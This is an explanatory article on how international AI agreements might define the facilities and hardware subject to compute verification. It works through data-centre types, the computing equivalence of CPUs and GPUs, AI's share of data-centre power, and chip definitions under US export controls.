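# Scope of compute verification in international AI agreements: which facilities and hardware are covered

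## What compute verification is and why its scope matters

Compute verification means checking whether parties are complying with an agreement about artificial intelligence by checking the computers they use for it. A government that promises to limit its AI development wants assurance that its rivals are doing the same, but outsiders can learn little from the software. A trained model is a file that an engineer can copy and carry away. The machines that produced it are easier to monitor because they are large, expensive, give off a lot of heat and can't be copied. No binding international agreement of this kind exists yet. Researchers have worked out how one might operate, often by borrowing from nuclear arms control, and a few have drafted terms.

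Suppose two states agree not to train any AI model with more than a fixed amount of computation. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a similar agreement, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of training. Such an agreement needs a scope rule, which lists the facilities and hardware it covers, so that inspectors know which buildings they may enter and which machines they may count. The list has to be specific because a bank's server hall, a university supercomputer, a shop's stock of gaming graphics cards and a purpose-built AI campus all hold processors that can multiply numbers.

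### Machines and units

A data centre is a building, or a group of buildings, that supplies many computers with power, cooling and network connections. Ordinary servers run on CPUs (central processing units), which are good at doing varied tasks a few at a time. An AI chip is a processor built or well suited for training and running AI models, which mostly means multiplying huge tables of numbers in parallel. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs and Google's TPUs are the usual examples, though experts disagree about which other chips count. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the data centre, which is the facility, from the cluster, which is the computing equipment it hosts. One building can hold several clusters, and one owner's cluster can spread over several buildings.

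Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference is the use of the finished model to do work. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) places fine-tuning between the two, as a further, more precise shaping of an existing model. All three run on much the same hardware, which is one reason an inspector who finds a room full of AI chips learns little about what the owner does with them.

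Two units recur, and they are easy to confuse. FLOP counts arithmetic operations in total, as an odometer counts kilometres. FLOP/s is the speed at which hardware performs them. An H100-equivalent is a unit of speed, equal to one NVIDIA H100 chip, or about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents that runs for 90 days at 40 per cent of its rated speed therefore performs

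10,000 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Half as many chips would reach the same total in twice the time. A cap written in FLOP therefore limits the product of chip count, chip speed and running time. An inspector who has only counted the chips knows the most computation a cluster could have done, but the cluster may have done far less.

### Why hardware is the thing to check

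AI development needs data, algorithms and computing power. Data and algorithms can be copied. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, sets out the case for verifying computing power. Frontier models need enormous amounts of computation, and the amount used in training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. The equipment is bulky enough to find, inspectors can measure it, and suppliers can withhold it. Production is also concentrated, with TSMC of Taiwan making about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips.

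Baker and colleagues considered other inputs to AI but preferred to verify chips, because electricity has many uses unrelated to AI, and stored data and algorithms take up too little space to find.

A finite stock of chips also helps inspectors with their hardest task, which is showing that something does not exist. Harack and colleagues point out that each chip inspectors account for leaves less computing power for hidden work. If sales records show that a country has received 500,000 AI chips, and inspectors have accounted for 480,000, at most 20,000 can be doing something else. This calculation fails if the country makes chips in secret. It also fails if the agreement leaves out relevant hardware, such as the most powerful consumer graphics cards, which Harack and colleagues note are nearly as capable as AI-specialised chips. A national count also misses developers who rent machines abroad,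 a workaround that the UN board's brief acknowledges.

### The steps of a verification regime

Nuclear verification offers two models. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether a state has diverted material from its civilian nuclear programme, while arms-control verification checks whether rival states are honouring limits they have negotiated. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) complain that AI writers switch between the two without distinguishing them. A cap on AI training would be a negotiated limit, as in arms control, but the day-to-day work of verifying it would look more like the IAEA's accounting, and Baker and colleagues started their framework from one the IAEA uses.

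Verification starts with companies and cloud providers declaring which large clusters they own and what they have used them for. Inspectors then visit the declared sites and compare the chips they find with the chips on the list. Next, verifiers monitor how the chips are used, which a chip count can't show. Baker and colleagues describe several tools for this: security features inside the chips that log their activity, taps on the network cables between chips, power sensors, interviews and whistleblower programmes. Finally, verifiers have to look for anything the state did not declare, partly through national technical means, which are the remote methods a state operates itself, such as satellites and signals intelligence.

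*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a possible compute verification agreement between the US and China. Both states would require advance notice of any training run above a set amount of computation on "covered chips". National law would require laboratories, cloud providers and cluster operators to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly governed secretariat would compare those records with chip inventories and request access to a site if it finds signs of a breach.

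Baker and colleagues reduce verification to four claims, which together imply that no large-scale violation has taken place. Each claim depends in part on which facilities and hardware the agreement covers.

| What the inspectors must establish | The cheat it guards against | What the scope rule settles |
|---|---|---|
| Declared uses took place as described | A false account of a training run | Who must file an account at all |
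| Declared uses obey the agreement | An honest account of a forbidden run, filed in the hope that nobody notices | Which runs inspectors examine |
| Declared clusters did no other large-scale work | A second, unreported run on known machines | Which machines must account for their time |
| No large undeclared clusters exist | A hidden site, or extra chips inside a known data centre | What inspectors are searching for |

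A state that intends to cheat will target the check it is most likely to evade, so the regime's chance of catching a violation is roughly that of the weakest of the four checks. If inspectors would catch each of the first three kinds of cheating nine times in ten but a hidden cluster only two times in ten, the regime's overall chance is about two in ten, and spending more on the other three checks would barely improve it.

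Baker and colleagues point out that a state could split its violation to stay below the agreement's threshold. If the agreement covers work that occupies 10,000 chips or more, a state could divert 6,000 chips at declared sites and hide another 6,000 elsewhere, and each part would fall below the threshold. They propose a buffer that sets the threshold for each separate check at half the overall figure, here 5,000 chips, so that two amounts that both escape notice cannot add up to a full violation.

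### Two ways to get the scope wrong

A scope rule can leave out machines that matter. None of the four checks covers those machines, so inspectors have almost no chance of catching a violation on them, however good the sensors are elsewhere. Whether a training run on uncovered hardware breaks the agreement depends on the drafting. If the cap limits all training, the run is a violation, but no one is checking for it. In Daley's version, the cap applies only to computation on covered chips, so the same run would not be a violation.

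One measure of this error is the rule's reach, the share of relevant computing capacity that it brings under verification. This percentage can mislead, because what matters for a training cap is the absolute size of the uncovered capacity and whether anyone can combine it for one job. If a hypothetical country has a million H100-equivalents of relevant hardware and the rule covers 800,000 of them, the rule's reach is 80 per cent. But if an operator could run the remaining 200,000 on one job for 90 days at the same 40 per cent of rated speed, they could perform about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, twenty times the run calculated above.

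The opposite error is to cover machines that have no bearing on the agreement. This wastes inspectors' time and exposes the inspected state's secrets. Daley observes that one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes, so an inspector who asks about chip counts, wiring and network traffic learns a good deal about all of them. Harack and colleagues expect armed forces to resist disclosing where all their chips are. Baker and colleagues warn that a low threshold would push inspectors towards consumer hardware, where sampling methods would struggle to tell a minor violation from statistical noise.

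Arms control has examples of both errors, and governments had reasons for each. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. As Daley recounts, the treaty signed later that year excluded underground tests, the category that needed intrusive inspection. This made the treaty verifiable but left a large activity outside it. Biological weapons posed the opposite problem. Equipment for making them looks like equipment for making vaccines or beer, so effective checks would have reached deep into civilian industry and its trade secrets. Harack and colleagues count this among the main reasons why the Biological Weapons Convention still has no formal verification protocol.

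Reducing one error tends to increase the other. Harack and colleagues write that exempting weaker hardware would leave a significant share of AI work ungoverned, at least at first, but would make the agreement much easier to carry out. Daley describes how bargaining can then deteriorate when a state restricts access because it fears espionage. The restrictions leave doubt, which domestic opponents use to demand still more access. A scope rule that excludes irrelevant machines from the start would remove some of the grounds for these disputes. *Trust, but P(verify)* calls definitions and mechanics "really annoying (and critical)".

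An agreement's initial scope can be widened later. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), a study of what nuclear treaties imply for agreements on AI chips, recommends building an initial, incomplete system with the authority to close its gaps quickly once there is political will. This favours starting with a narrow rule and a workable procedure for widening it. The risk is that the procedure goes unused while the stock of uncovered hardware grows.

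### Where checks on infrastructure fit

Counting chips and visiting data centres is one of several ways to verify a promise about AI. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a Safe AI Forum paper by American, Chinese and other authors, distinguish three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. They start by asking how a governance goal becomes a concrete claim that somebody can check, and find that the available mechanisms vary in maturity.

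The names correspond roughly to methods described elsewhere. "Oversight" suggests the audits and whistleblower protections on the UN board's list, which depend on people having access and being willing to speak. "Proof" suggests cryptography. In one cryptographic scheme that Harack and colleagues describe, a developer publishes a short string that commits it to a particular set of data without revealing the data. Later, a jointly secured data centre runs tests on the real data, confirms that it matches the string, and releases only the result. "Infrastructure" suggests the chips, buildings and networks.

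The approaches depend on one another, most visibly in matters of scope. A cryptographic proof can establish that a declared run obeyed the rules, but not that no other run took place on a cluster unknown to the verifier. Harack and colleagues therefore assume that both sides have inspected all the hardware involved in their scheme, throughout all relevant data centres, and keep it under continuous monitoring, but someone still has to define which data centres are relevant.

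Verification methods also differ in how close they are to being ready. The same authors think that devices attached outside the chips might take as little as several months of focused effort, whereas new features inside the chips would take several years to spread through the world's stock. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, expert views on hardware-enabled checks between rival states range from achievable in two years for tens of millions of dollars to impossible. Declaring sites and chips requires no new technology, so it is a plausible first step if the parties agree on what to declare.

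### The diplomatic position in late 2026

The United States and China have not begun, at least in public, to work out which facilities and hardware an AI agreement would cover. Talks between the two governments on AI safety were a main result of the May 2026 summit in Beijing between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In September, during Xi's state visit to the United States, the governments announced a regular dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a report by ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both official texts. Neither passage mentions data centres, chips or inspections. The American text refers to "Super Intelligence", the term Trump prefers, while the Chinese text refers to "AI".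 This difference is harmless in a promise to talk, but a treaty obliging states to declare equipment would need agreed definitions, because they would determine what each state had to declare.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. On 19 November, Euronews ran the headline *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A day later the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Counting chips would do little to verify this promise because it concerns conduct. As of 28 November, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

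## How general-purpose data centres differ from AI-specialised ones

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider a rule requiring states to declare every data centre above about 5 megawatts (MW). They expect it to cover hundreds or thousands of sites. Most would hold no AI chips, and some would run classified government networks. Whether a narrower rule can safely exclude the sites without AI chips depends on how much they differ from AI data centres and whether they stay different.

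A general-purpose data centre runs mainly on CPUs and serves websites, databases, storage and business software. An AI-specialised data centre holds AI chips joined by fast networks and packed densely into racks, which are server cabinets about the size of a large refrigerator. No sharp line separates the two. Epoch AI, a research group that maps large AI sites, uses the term "AI data center" for any group of neighbouring buildings that share an owner or operator and run hardware specialised for AI. Read literally, this definition includes an ordinary cloud site with one hall of GPUs.

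### Part by part

Both types contain the same kinds of equipment: servers, storage, network switches, cooling, and batteries and generators for power cuts. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that tracks energy use, estimates in *Energy demand from AI* that servers use on average around 60 per cent of the electricity in a modern data centre, though the shares vary between sites. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* describes how AI sites differ from the usual pattern. Loizeau (2025), in *The rise of AI is reshaping data-centre infrastructure and site deployment strategy*, gives figures for individual racks, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates what AI sites cost. Tech Monitor quotes Chris Sharp, chief technology officer of the data-centre company Digital Realty, on cabling.

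| Part | General-purpose | AI-specialised | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main processors | CPUs, at roughly 0.2 kW each | AI chips; an H100 takes up to 1.7 kW, including its share of cooling and other overheads | Loizeau |
| Power per rack | Within the 30 kW or so that air can cool | Over 40 kW in 2025, with 200–250 kW projected for 2030 | Loizeau |
| Cooling | Mostly air | Liquid, for the densest racks | Loizeau |
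| Rack weight | Light enough for a raised floor | Can exceed 2,000 kg | Loizeau |
| Internal network | Standard cabling | Often five to ten times as much cabling | Tech Monitor |
| Changes in load | Comparatively smooth | Repeated swings of more than half of rated capacity within a second | IEA |
| Power of the whole site | 10–25 MW | Can exceed 100 MW; the largest has 1,037 MW for its computers alone | IEA, Epoch AI |
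| Capital cost | Varies with the mix of servers and storage | About $38 billion per gigawatt (GW) of computing equipment | Epoch AI |

Most of these differences follow from the choice of processor. A CPU uses much of its area to handle varied instructions, predict which will come next and store recently used data. An AI chip devotes far more of its area to identical arithmetic units that multiply in parallel, so it does more arithmetic per second and uses more electricity.

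Chips that are training a model have to sit close together because they exchange results constantly, and short links between them are faster and cheaper than long ones. A web server, by contrast, can answer a customer without exchanging data with the server beside it. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 puts 72 GPUs into a single rack-sized server. At the H100's 1.7 kW of site power per chip, that rack would account for about 120 kW, and these newer chips draw more than an H100. According to the IEA, the power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025 and should rise another fourfold by 2027.

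Dense racks need liquid cooling because nearly all the electricity that enters a rack leaves it as heat, and air carries heat poorly. Removing 120 kW from a cabinet the size of a refrigerator takes about 8 cubic metres of air a second if the air warms by 12 degrees, but only about 2.4 litres of water a second for the same warming. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which coolant runs through metal plates that absorb the heat, then passes it to water that releases it outdoors. The pipes, coolant and tightly packed equipment also make these racks too heavy for many raised floors.

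During training, the power draw of an AI data centre rises and falls sharply because thousands of chips calculate at the same moment and then pause together to exchange results. Operators install batteries to absorb these swings. A general-purpose data centre runs many unrelated jobs, so their peaks and lulls largely cancel out.

AI sites are also larger. Web services benefit from being near their users, which favours many moderate-sized sites, while a big training run is easiest to manage in one place. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. A gigawatt of AI computing costs $38 billion, of which about $26 billion is for servers and networks and $12 billion is for land, buildings and utility works. An owner who already has a suitable building would therefore still have to pay about two-thirds of the total.

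### How many CPUs equal one H100

A scope rule that ignores CPUs is safe only if nobody can do much AI work on them. The rated speed of a CPU is the product of three numbers: its cores (the separate processors within the chip), its clock cycles per second, and the operations each core completes per cycle. Suppose a server CPU has 64 cores, runs at 2.5 billion cycles a second and completes 128 16-bit operations per core per cycle. Its speed is

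64 × (2.5 × 10⁹) × 128 ≈ 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

An H100 performs 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so matching it would take about 48 of these CPUs. The number varies widely with the CPU's age. It would take about 190 older chips with 32 cores and 64 operations per core per cycle. Some recent CPUs have a unit for multiplying tables of numbers, which can raise the rate to 1,024 operations per core per cycle. Six such chips with 64 cores each would match an H100 on paper.

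In the middle case, 48 CPUs replace one H100. If each CPU uses an eighth as much power as an H100, as Loizeau estimates for traditional CPUs, together they draw about 10 kW, six times as much as the H100.

By the same figures, all the world's ordinary servers together have roughly twice the computing power of one very large AI site. Gartner (2026), a market research firm, expects conventional servers to use 195 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2026, an average draw of about 22 GW. At 0.2 kW per CPU, that would power around 110 million CPUs, equivalent to about 2.3 million H100s at 48 CPUs per H100. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, an AI site in Memphis, Tennessee, has 1.1 million H100-equivalents. (Epoch AI compares chips by their 8-bit speed, which gives much the same result as 16-bit speed for most recent AI chips.) The estimate for ordinary servers is crude, and a different mix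 of old and new CPUs could change it severalfold.

Training on CPUs would be slower still because of the network. In the simplest form of large-scale training, every machine holds a copy of the model, processes its own slice of the data and calculates how each parameter should change. The machines must then combine their results before starting the next step. With a standard method, each machine sends data equal to about twice the size of the model at every step.

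Take a small model with 7 billion parameters of two bytes each. Every machine has to send about 28 gigabytes per step. If a step covers 4 million tokens (fragments of text), and each token costs about six operations per parameter, the arithmetic comes to 1.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. At 40 per cent of rated speed, a thousand H100s would finish it in about 0.4 seconds, and so would the 48,000 CPUs that match them on paper. The difference comes when they exchange results:

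| | 1,000 H100s | 48,000 CPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Network link per machine or chip | 400 gigabits a second | 25 gigabits a second |
| Arithmetic per step | 0.4 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| Exchange per step | 0.6 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Total | 1 second | 9.4 seconds |

The link speeds are illustrative, but the gap is realistic. The CPUs would spend more than nine-tenths of each step waiting. Engineers can reduce the delay by splitting the model between machines, calculating while data is in transit, or exchanging results less often. They could also give ordinary servers faster links, but those links are part of what makes an AI site expensive. An agreement that only caps large training runs therefore loses little by excluding ordinary CPUs. The case for excluding them is weaker if the agreement also restricts inference, which needs much less communication between machines.

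### AI work in general-purpose sites

General-purpose data centres also host AI work, and some of it needs no AI chips because CPUs can run small language models adequately. A language model produces text one token at a time, and for each token the processor has to read the model's parameters from memory. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes, so a CPU server whose memory delivers 300 gigabytes a second could produce at most about 19 tokens a second for one user. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) equates 10 tokens a second with about 450 words a minute, which is faster than most people read. With a model of 400 billion parameters, all of them used for every token, the same server would need almost three seconds per token, so CPUs are hardly usable for large models.

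Many ordinary online services now include some AI. In *How much electricity does AI consume?*, Ritchie calculates that 10 billion chatbot queries a day, at a high estimate of one watt-hour each, would use about 2 per cent of the electricity that AI-focused data centres consumed in 2025. Ritchie suspects that much of the rest goes to AI inside other products, such as search summaries, social media feeds, content moderation, advertising and translation. Not all of that runs on CPUs, and companies do not publish a breakdown, but the owner of a large general-purpose site would still find it hard to promise that no AI of any kind runs there. A promise that no large-scale AI work takes place there would be more realistic.

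Cloud companies also install AI chips in buildings that look ordinary. According to Epoch AI, Amazon Web Services' standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside but can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processor. Such a site is mixed-use if it also holds a substantial amount of other computing hardware. Epoch AI expects the design to become less workable as chips grow hotter, so these buildings may complicate verification more for current AI chips than for later ones.

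Other AI chips are in colocation sites, where a landlord supplies the building, power and cooling, and tenants bring their own machines. Globaia, which republishes Epoch AI's data, lists 11,000 H100s and 1,448 older A100s at a site called xAI QTS Atlanta; QTS is a colocation company. At 1.7 kW each, the H100s need about 19 MW, well within the 10–25 MW that the IEA gives for a traditional data centre. Yet if they ran for 90 days at 40 per cent of their rated speed, they would perform about 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A site's power rating is therefore weak evidence of whether it could hold a large training cluster.

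Rented space also complicates declarations, because the landlord knows the power bill while the tenant knows what the chips are used for. Epoch AI notes that the arrangements between AI developers and their cloud providers at a given site are often secret. Most of the hardware also goes to shared facilities. Tech Monitor cites a forecast by the research firm IDC that almost three-quarters of servers with built-in AI accelerators will end up in cloud or shared environments.

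Scientific supercomputers combine CPUs and GPUs for work such as climate modelling, and researchers also use them to train AI. The UK's flagship public supercomputers, Isambard-AI and Dawn, have a combined capacity of only about 10 MW, based on DSIT's estimate that the UK public sector will need 0.2 GW of computing by 2030, 20 times what the two machines provide.

Much scientific AI uses very little compute by the standards of an international agreement. DSIT describes RETFound, a model that diagnoses eye disease, which researchers trained on 8 to 16 A100s over about a month. An A100 is roughly a third as fast as an H100, so 16 of them amount to about five H100-equivalents. A run on 10,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days would use about 6,000 times as much compute. A rule that covered every machine doing AI would include projects like RETFound, which a training cap does not need to cover to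 meet its aims.

### AI's share of data-centre power

Scher and Thiergart argued in 2024 against making data-centre buildings the target of verification, partly because most of them had nothing to do with AI. They cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that more than 80 per cent of data-centre power went to other uses. That estimate is now out of date. According to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026), which uses IEA figures, data centres consumed 485 TWh in 2025, of which AI-focused sites used 155 TWh, or 32 per cent. Consumption at AI-focused sites grew by 50 per cent that year and the total by 17 per cent, which implies an AI share of about 25 per cent in 2024.

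Gartner counts servers rather than sites and lists cooling separately, so its shares look lower at first.

| | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI servers | 95 TWh | 175 TWh | 258 TWh |
| Conventional servers | 193 TWh | 195 TWh | 200 TWh |
| Cooling and other infrastructure | 159 TWh | 195 TWh | 243 TWh |
| AI servers as a share of all data-centre electricity | 21% | 31% | 37% |
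| AI servers as a share of server electricity | 33% | 47% | 56% |

The last row is the fairer comparison with the IEA's figure for AI-focused sites, because that figure includes their cooling. The two nearly agree for 2025. A third method starts from chip sales. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW to run at full power, including cooling and other overheads. Gartner put the power demand of all data centres that year at 104 GW, so AI chips would account for about 29 per cent. Three methods with different weaknesses therefore put AI's share at around a third in 2025. Gartner's forecast for 2026 implies a share closer to half, if AI servers bear their proportional share of the cooling.

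These percentages depend on what counts as a data centre. Our World in Data compares the IEA's total with S&P Global's estimate of 788 TWh for 2025, which includes cryptocurrency mining. The same 155 TWh of AI use would be only 20 per cent of S&P Global's total.

Forecasts for ordinary computing also vary. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026), a presentation of the IEA's projections, shows electricity use tripling at AI-optimised sites between 2025 and 2030 and growing by 40 per cent at conventional ones. Gartner expects conventional servers to grow by only 1 to 2 per cent a year to 2027. Under either forecast, general-purpose sites will remain a large part of the industry, and a rule covering them all would still subject many irrelevant machines to inspection.

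Electricity use also understates AI chips' share of the world's AI-relevant computing capacity. Thirty gigawatts would run about 18 million H100s at 1.7 kW each. The world's CPUs amount to an estimated 2.3 million H100-equivalents, as calculated above, so ordinary servers perform only about a tenth of the arithmetic while using more than half of all server electricity. The gap is probably wider, because newer AI chips do more work per watt than an H100. A scope rule confined to AI chips could therefore cover most of the relevant computing capacity while leaving out most servers.

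### How AI chips are spread across sites

A few sites hold much of the hardware. Epoch AI tracks 96 AI data centres, whose computing equipment has a combined capacity of 15.1 GW. The five with the most computing power, all in the United States, total about 4.4 million H100-equivalents. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) finds that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one site in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 78,000 H100-equivalents, or about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2.

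The rest of the chips are harder to locate. As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the sites it tracks hold 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. Its September estimate was 44 per cent, across 86 sites. Adding ten more sites raised the estimate by only two percentage points, partly because the world's stock of chips also grew.

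Epoch AI mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024, covers the United States more thoroughly than other countries, and prioritises large sites, so the missing half is not necessarily in general-purpose buildings. Epoch AI also warns that the many AI sites below 100 MW could together provide significant computing power. A rule that covered only the best-known campuses might reach half of the world's AI capacity, or much less.

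*The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter article by currentclimatedp, suggests that modest sites near cities may become more typical of the industry than remote gigawatt campuses. It cites two findings from the IEA's 2026 report: that inference now uses more energy than training, and that data centres still cluster around cities and fibre networks. Loizeau gives a technical reason to expect this shift: inference, unlike training, has to respond to users quickly and so benefits from being near them. If the suggestion is right, more AI chips will end up in buildings of the size and location that people now associate with ordinary computing.

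### How a site changes type

A data centre building outlasts the servers inside it. Operators have traditionally planned for a data centre to last 10 to 15 years, according to Tech Monitor, while NVIDIA now releases new chips so quickly that earlier equipment is slow by comparison within a few years. Each time an operator replaces its servers, it can install a different kind.

The simplest conversion keeps the existing power supply and air cooling. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 MW, or 1.2 kW each, and note that some H100s use air cooling. (Loizeau's figure of 1.7 kW per chip includes more overheads.) A rack at the 30 kW limit could hold 24 H100s in three eight-chip servers, so 5,000 would fill just over 200 racks. A hall that supports only 10 to 12 kW per rack could take one of these servers in each, so the operator would need 625 racks. Spreading the chips out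 makes the network longer and more expensive but avoids rebuilding the hall.

The newest and densest racks require more work. The operator may have to strengthen the floor, bring heavier electrical equipment to each row and install pipes for liquid cooling. Loizeau describes a liquid-cooling retrofit as a significant investment that also changes how staff run the site, though in some cases it cuts a data centre's total power use by more than 10 per cent. That saving leaves room for more chips on the same grid connection.

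Converting a general-purpose data centre for AI could take months if the site stays within its existing electrical limits, but may take years if it needs more power. If the building already has enough power and cooling, the operator only has to obtain, install and connect the servers. Ostrovsky reports that xAI brought a 140 MW data centre online in 122 days, using gas turbines for power. Refitting one hall of a working site should take less time, provided the chips are available. If the site needs a larger power supply, the wait is two to three years for a transformer and about five for a gas turbine, according to currentclimatedp's summary of the IEA report. By comparison, the IEA says a new data centre can be operational in two to three years.

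Owners have good commercial reasons to convert general-purpose data centres to AI use. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy estimate that a one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100 MW AI site in the United States more than $500 million over its life, so a building that already has a working grid connection is valuable. *AI data centers are taking over new capacity* (Cawley, November 2026) reports that AI is filling new space as soon as builders finish it. Conversion would therefore not, by itself, suggest that a state was trying to cheat.

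Converting even part of a general-purpose data centre to AI use can make a state's declaration wrong. Suppose a government lists a 20 MW site as general-purpose in January, and by June the operator has given a quarter of the power to H100s. At 1.2 to 1.7 kW each, that is enough for 2,900 to 4,200 of them, and a full conversion would allow 12,000 to 17,000. If the agreement requires a new declaration only once a year, the label could be wrong for months even though nobody lied. Half-empty buildings make this more likely. The IEA notes that data centres fill up with servers gradually and often start with a larger grid connection than they need, so an operator can add AI racks without removing anything or requesting more power.

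A site's power and cooling limits change more slowly than the contents of its racks, so recording those limits in the declaration would give inspectors a ceiling on the site's computing capacity. But that ceiling rises as chips improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips do about 1.6 times as much computing per watt each year. In Epoch AI's records for the largest sites, computing capacity has doubled every seven months and power every ten, which implies a rate nearer 1.4. After three years at those rates, the same 20 MW could support between 35,000 and 70,000 H100-equivalents.

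## Which chips count as AI hardware

A rule confined to AI chips could leave out most of the world's servers and still cover most of the relevant computing capacity, but it needs a definition of an AI chip that inspectors can apply. The definition is hard to write because AI chips differ from other processors only in degree, so it has to set a threshold, and a designer who knows the threshold can build a chip that falls just below it. NVIDIA has built several such chips since 2022 to comply with American export controls, and they are the best available evidence of how well a chip definition works in practice.

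### Six possible tests

A treaty could define AI chips by their design purpose, speed, speed per unit of chip area, data transfer rate, marketing, or name. Each of these tests includes some irrelevant chips and misses some relevant ones.

| Test | What it wrongly takes in | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Design purpose | Small AI circuits in cameras and phones | Graphics or scientific chips that buyers use for AI |
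| Speed | Fast gaming cards and some server CPUs | Slower chips in large numbers |
| Speed per unit of area | Small, efficient chips, including phone processors | Chips that spread their circuits over more silicon than they need |
| Memory or chip-to-chip bandwidth | Network switches, which move data but do little arithmetic | Fast chips whose maker has slowed the links |
| Marketing for data centres | Small server cards for video and light AI work | Gaming cards with much the same circuits |
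| A named list | Obsolete models that nobody has removed | Models released after the list, or sold under a new name |

The tests also differ in what an inspector has to find out. Design purpose depends on a company's intentions, which the company can describe as it likes, and it can rewrite its brochures just as easily. Speed and bandwidth are things a laboratory can measure. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule on chip sales to China, requires an independent American laboratory to test every shipment before export, though the laboratory may test a representative sample. (The Bureau is the part of the US Commerce Department that writes export controls.)

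A named list is the easiest to apply, because an inspector only has to read model numbers. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia listed the existing types of missile and set out how far a missile had to differ from them to count as a new type. But new missiles take many years to develop, whereas chip makers release new models about every year, so a list of AI chips would need amending at least that often.

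### Measuring speed with TPP

The American controls measure a chip's speed by its total processing performance (TPP), and Scher and colleagues borrow the measure for their draft agreement. TPP counts multiply-accumulate operations, in which a processor multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulates per second) × (bit length of the numbers).

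The 2 follows an industry convention of counting the multiplication and the addition separately. An H100 performs about 495 trillion multiply-accumulates a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is

2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840.

The bit length is the number of binary digits a chip uses to store each number. Shorter numbers are less precise but need smaller circuits, so a chip can often process 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Halving the bit length while doubling the speed leaves TPP unchanged. The H100, for example, performs 990 trillion multiply-accumulates a second at 8 bits, and 2 × 990 × 8 is again 15,840. If a chip's formats give different results, the highest one counts, so a company can't lower the figure by quoting a slower format. The formula uses the theoretical peak speed, excluding the doubling that chipmakers often advertise by assuming the chip can skip zeros.

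TPP does not measure memory performance. NVIDIA's H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100, and so the same TPP, but it reads from memory at 4.8 terabytes a second, compared with the H100's 3.35. Memory speed often limits how fast a chip can generate text, so the H200 is better for running large models.

TPP is also awkward to use with a cap on training. Scher and colleagues count a training run's operations either as their 16-bit equivalent or as the raw total in the format the developer used, whichever is higher. An H100 training at 8 bits therefore uses up a developer's allowance twice as fast as one training at 16 bits, though both have the same TPP. To work out the most FLOP a cluster could have performed, an inspector has to start from the chips' speed in the shortest format that works for training.

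A chip's performance density is its TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. An H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.5. The export controls use density alongside TPP because a buyer who can't obtain one large chip may be able to do the same work with several small, efficient ones.

### How the American definition changed

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced controls on advanced computing chips bound for China. They covered chips that scored at least 4,800 on what is now the total processing performance (TPP) scale and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. NVIDIA's A100 met both conditions, with a TPP of 4,992 and a link of exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Because the controls applied only to chips that met both, a chip with a slower link was not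 covered. NVIDIA soon offered Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its link cut to 400 gigabytes a second, and later the H800, an H100 with a similarly slowed link. Both kept their full speed for AI arithmetic.

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced this test with one based on TPP and performance density. The thresholds appear in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which reprints the entry for advanced chips, number 3A090 on the US control list. The entry has two main tiers:

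- The upper tier covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.
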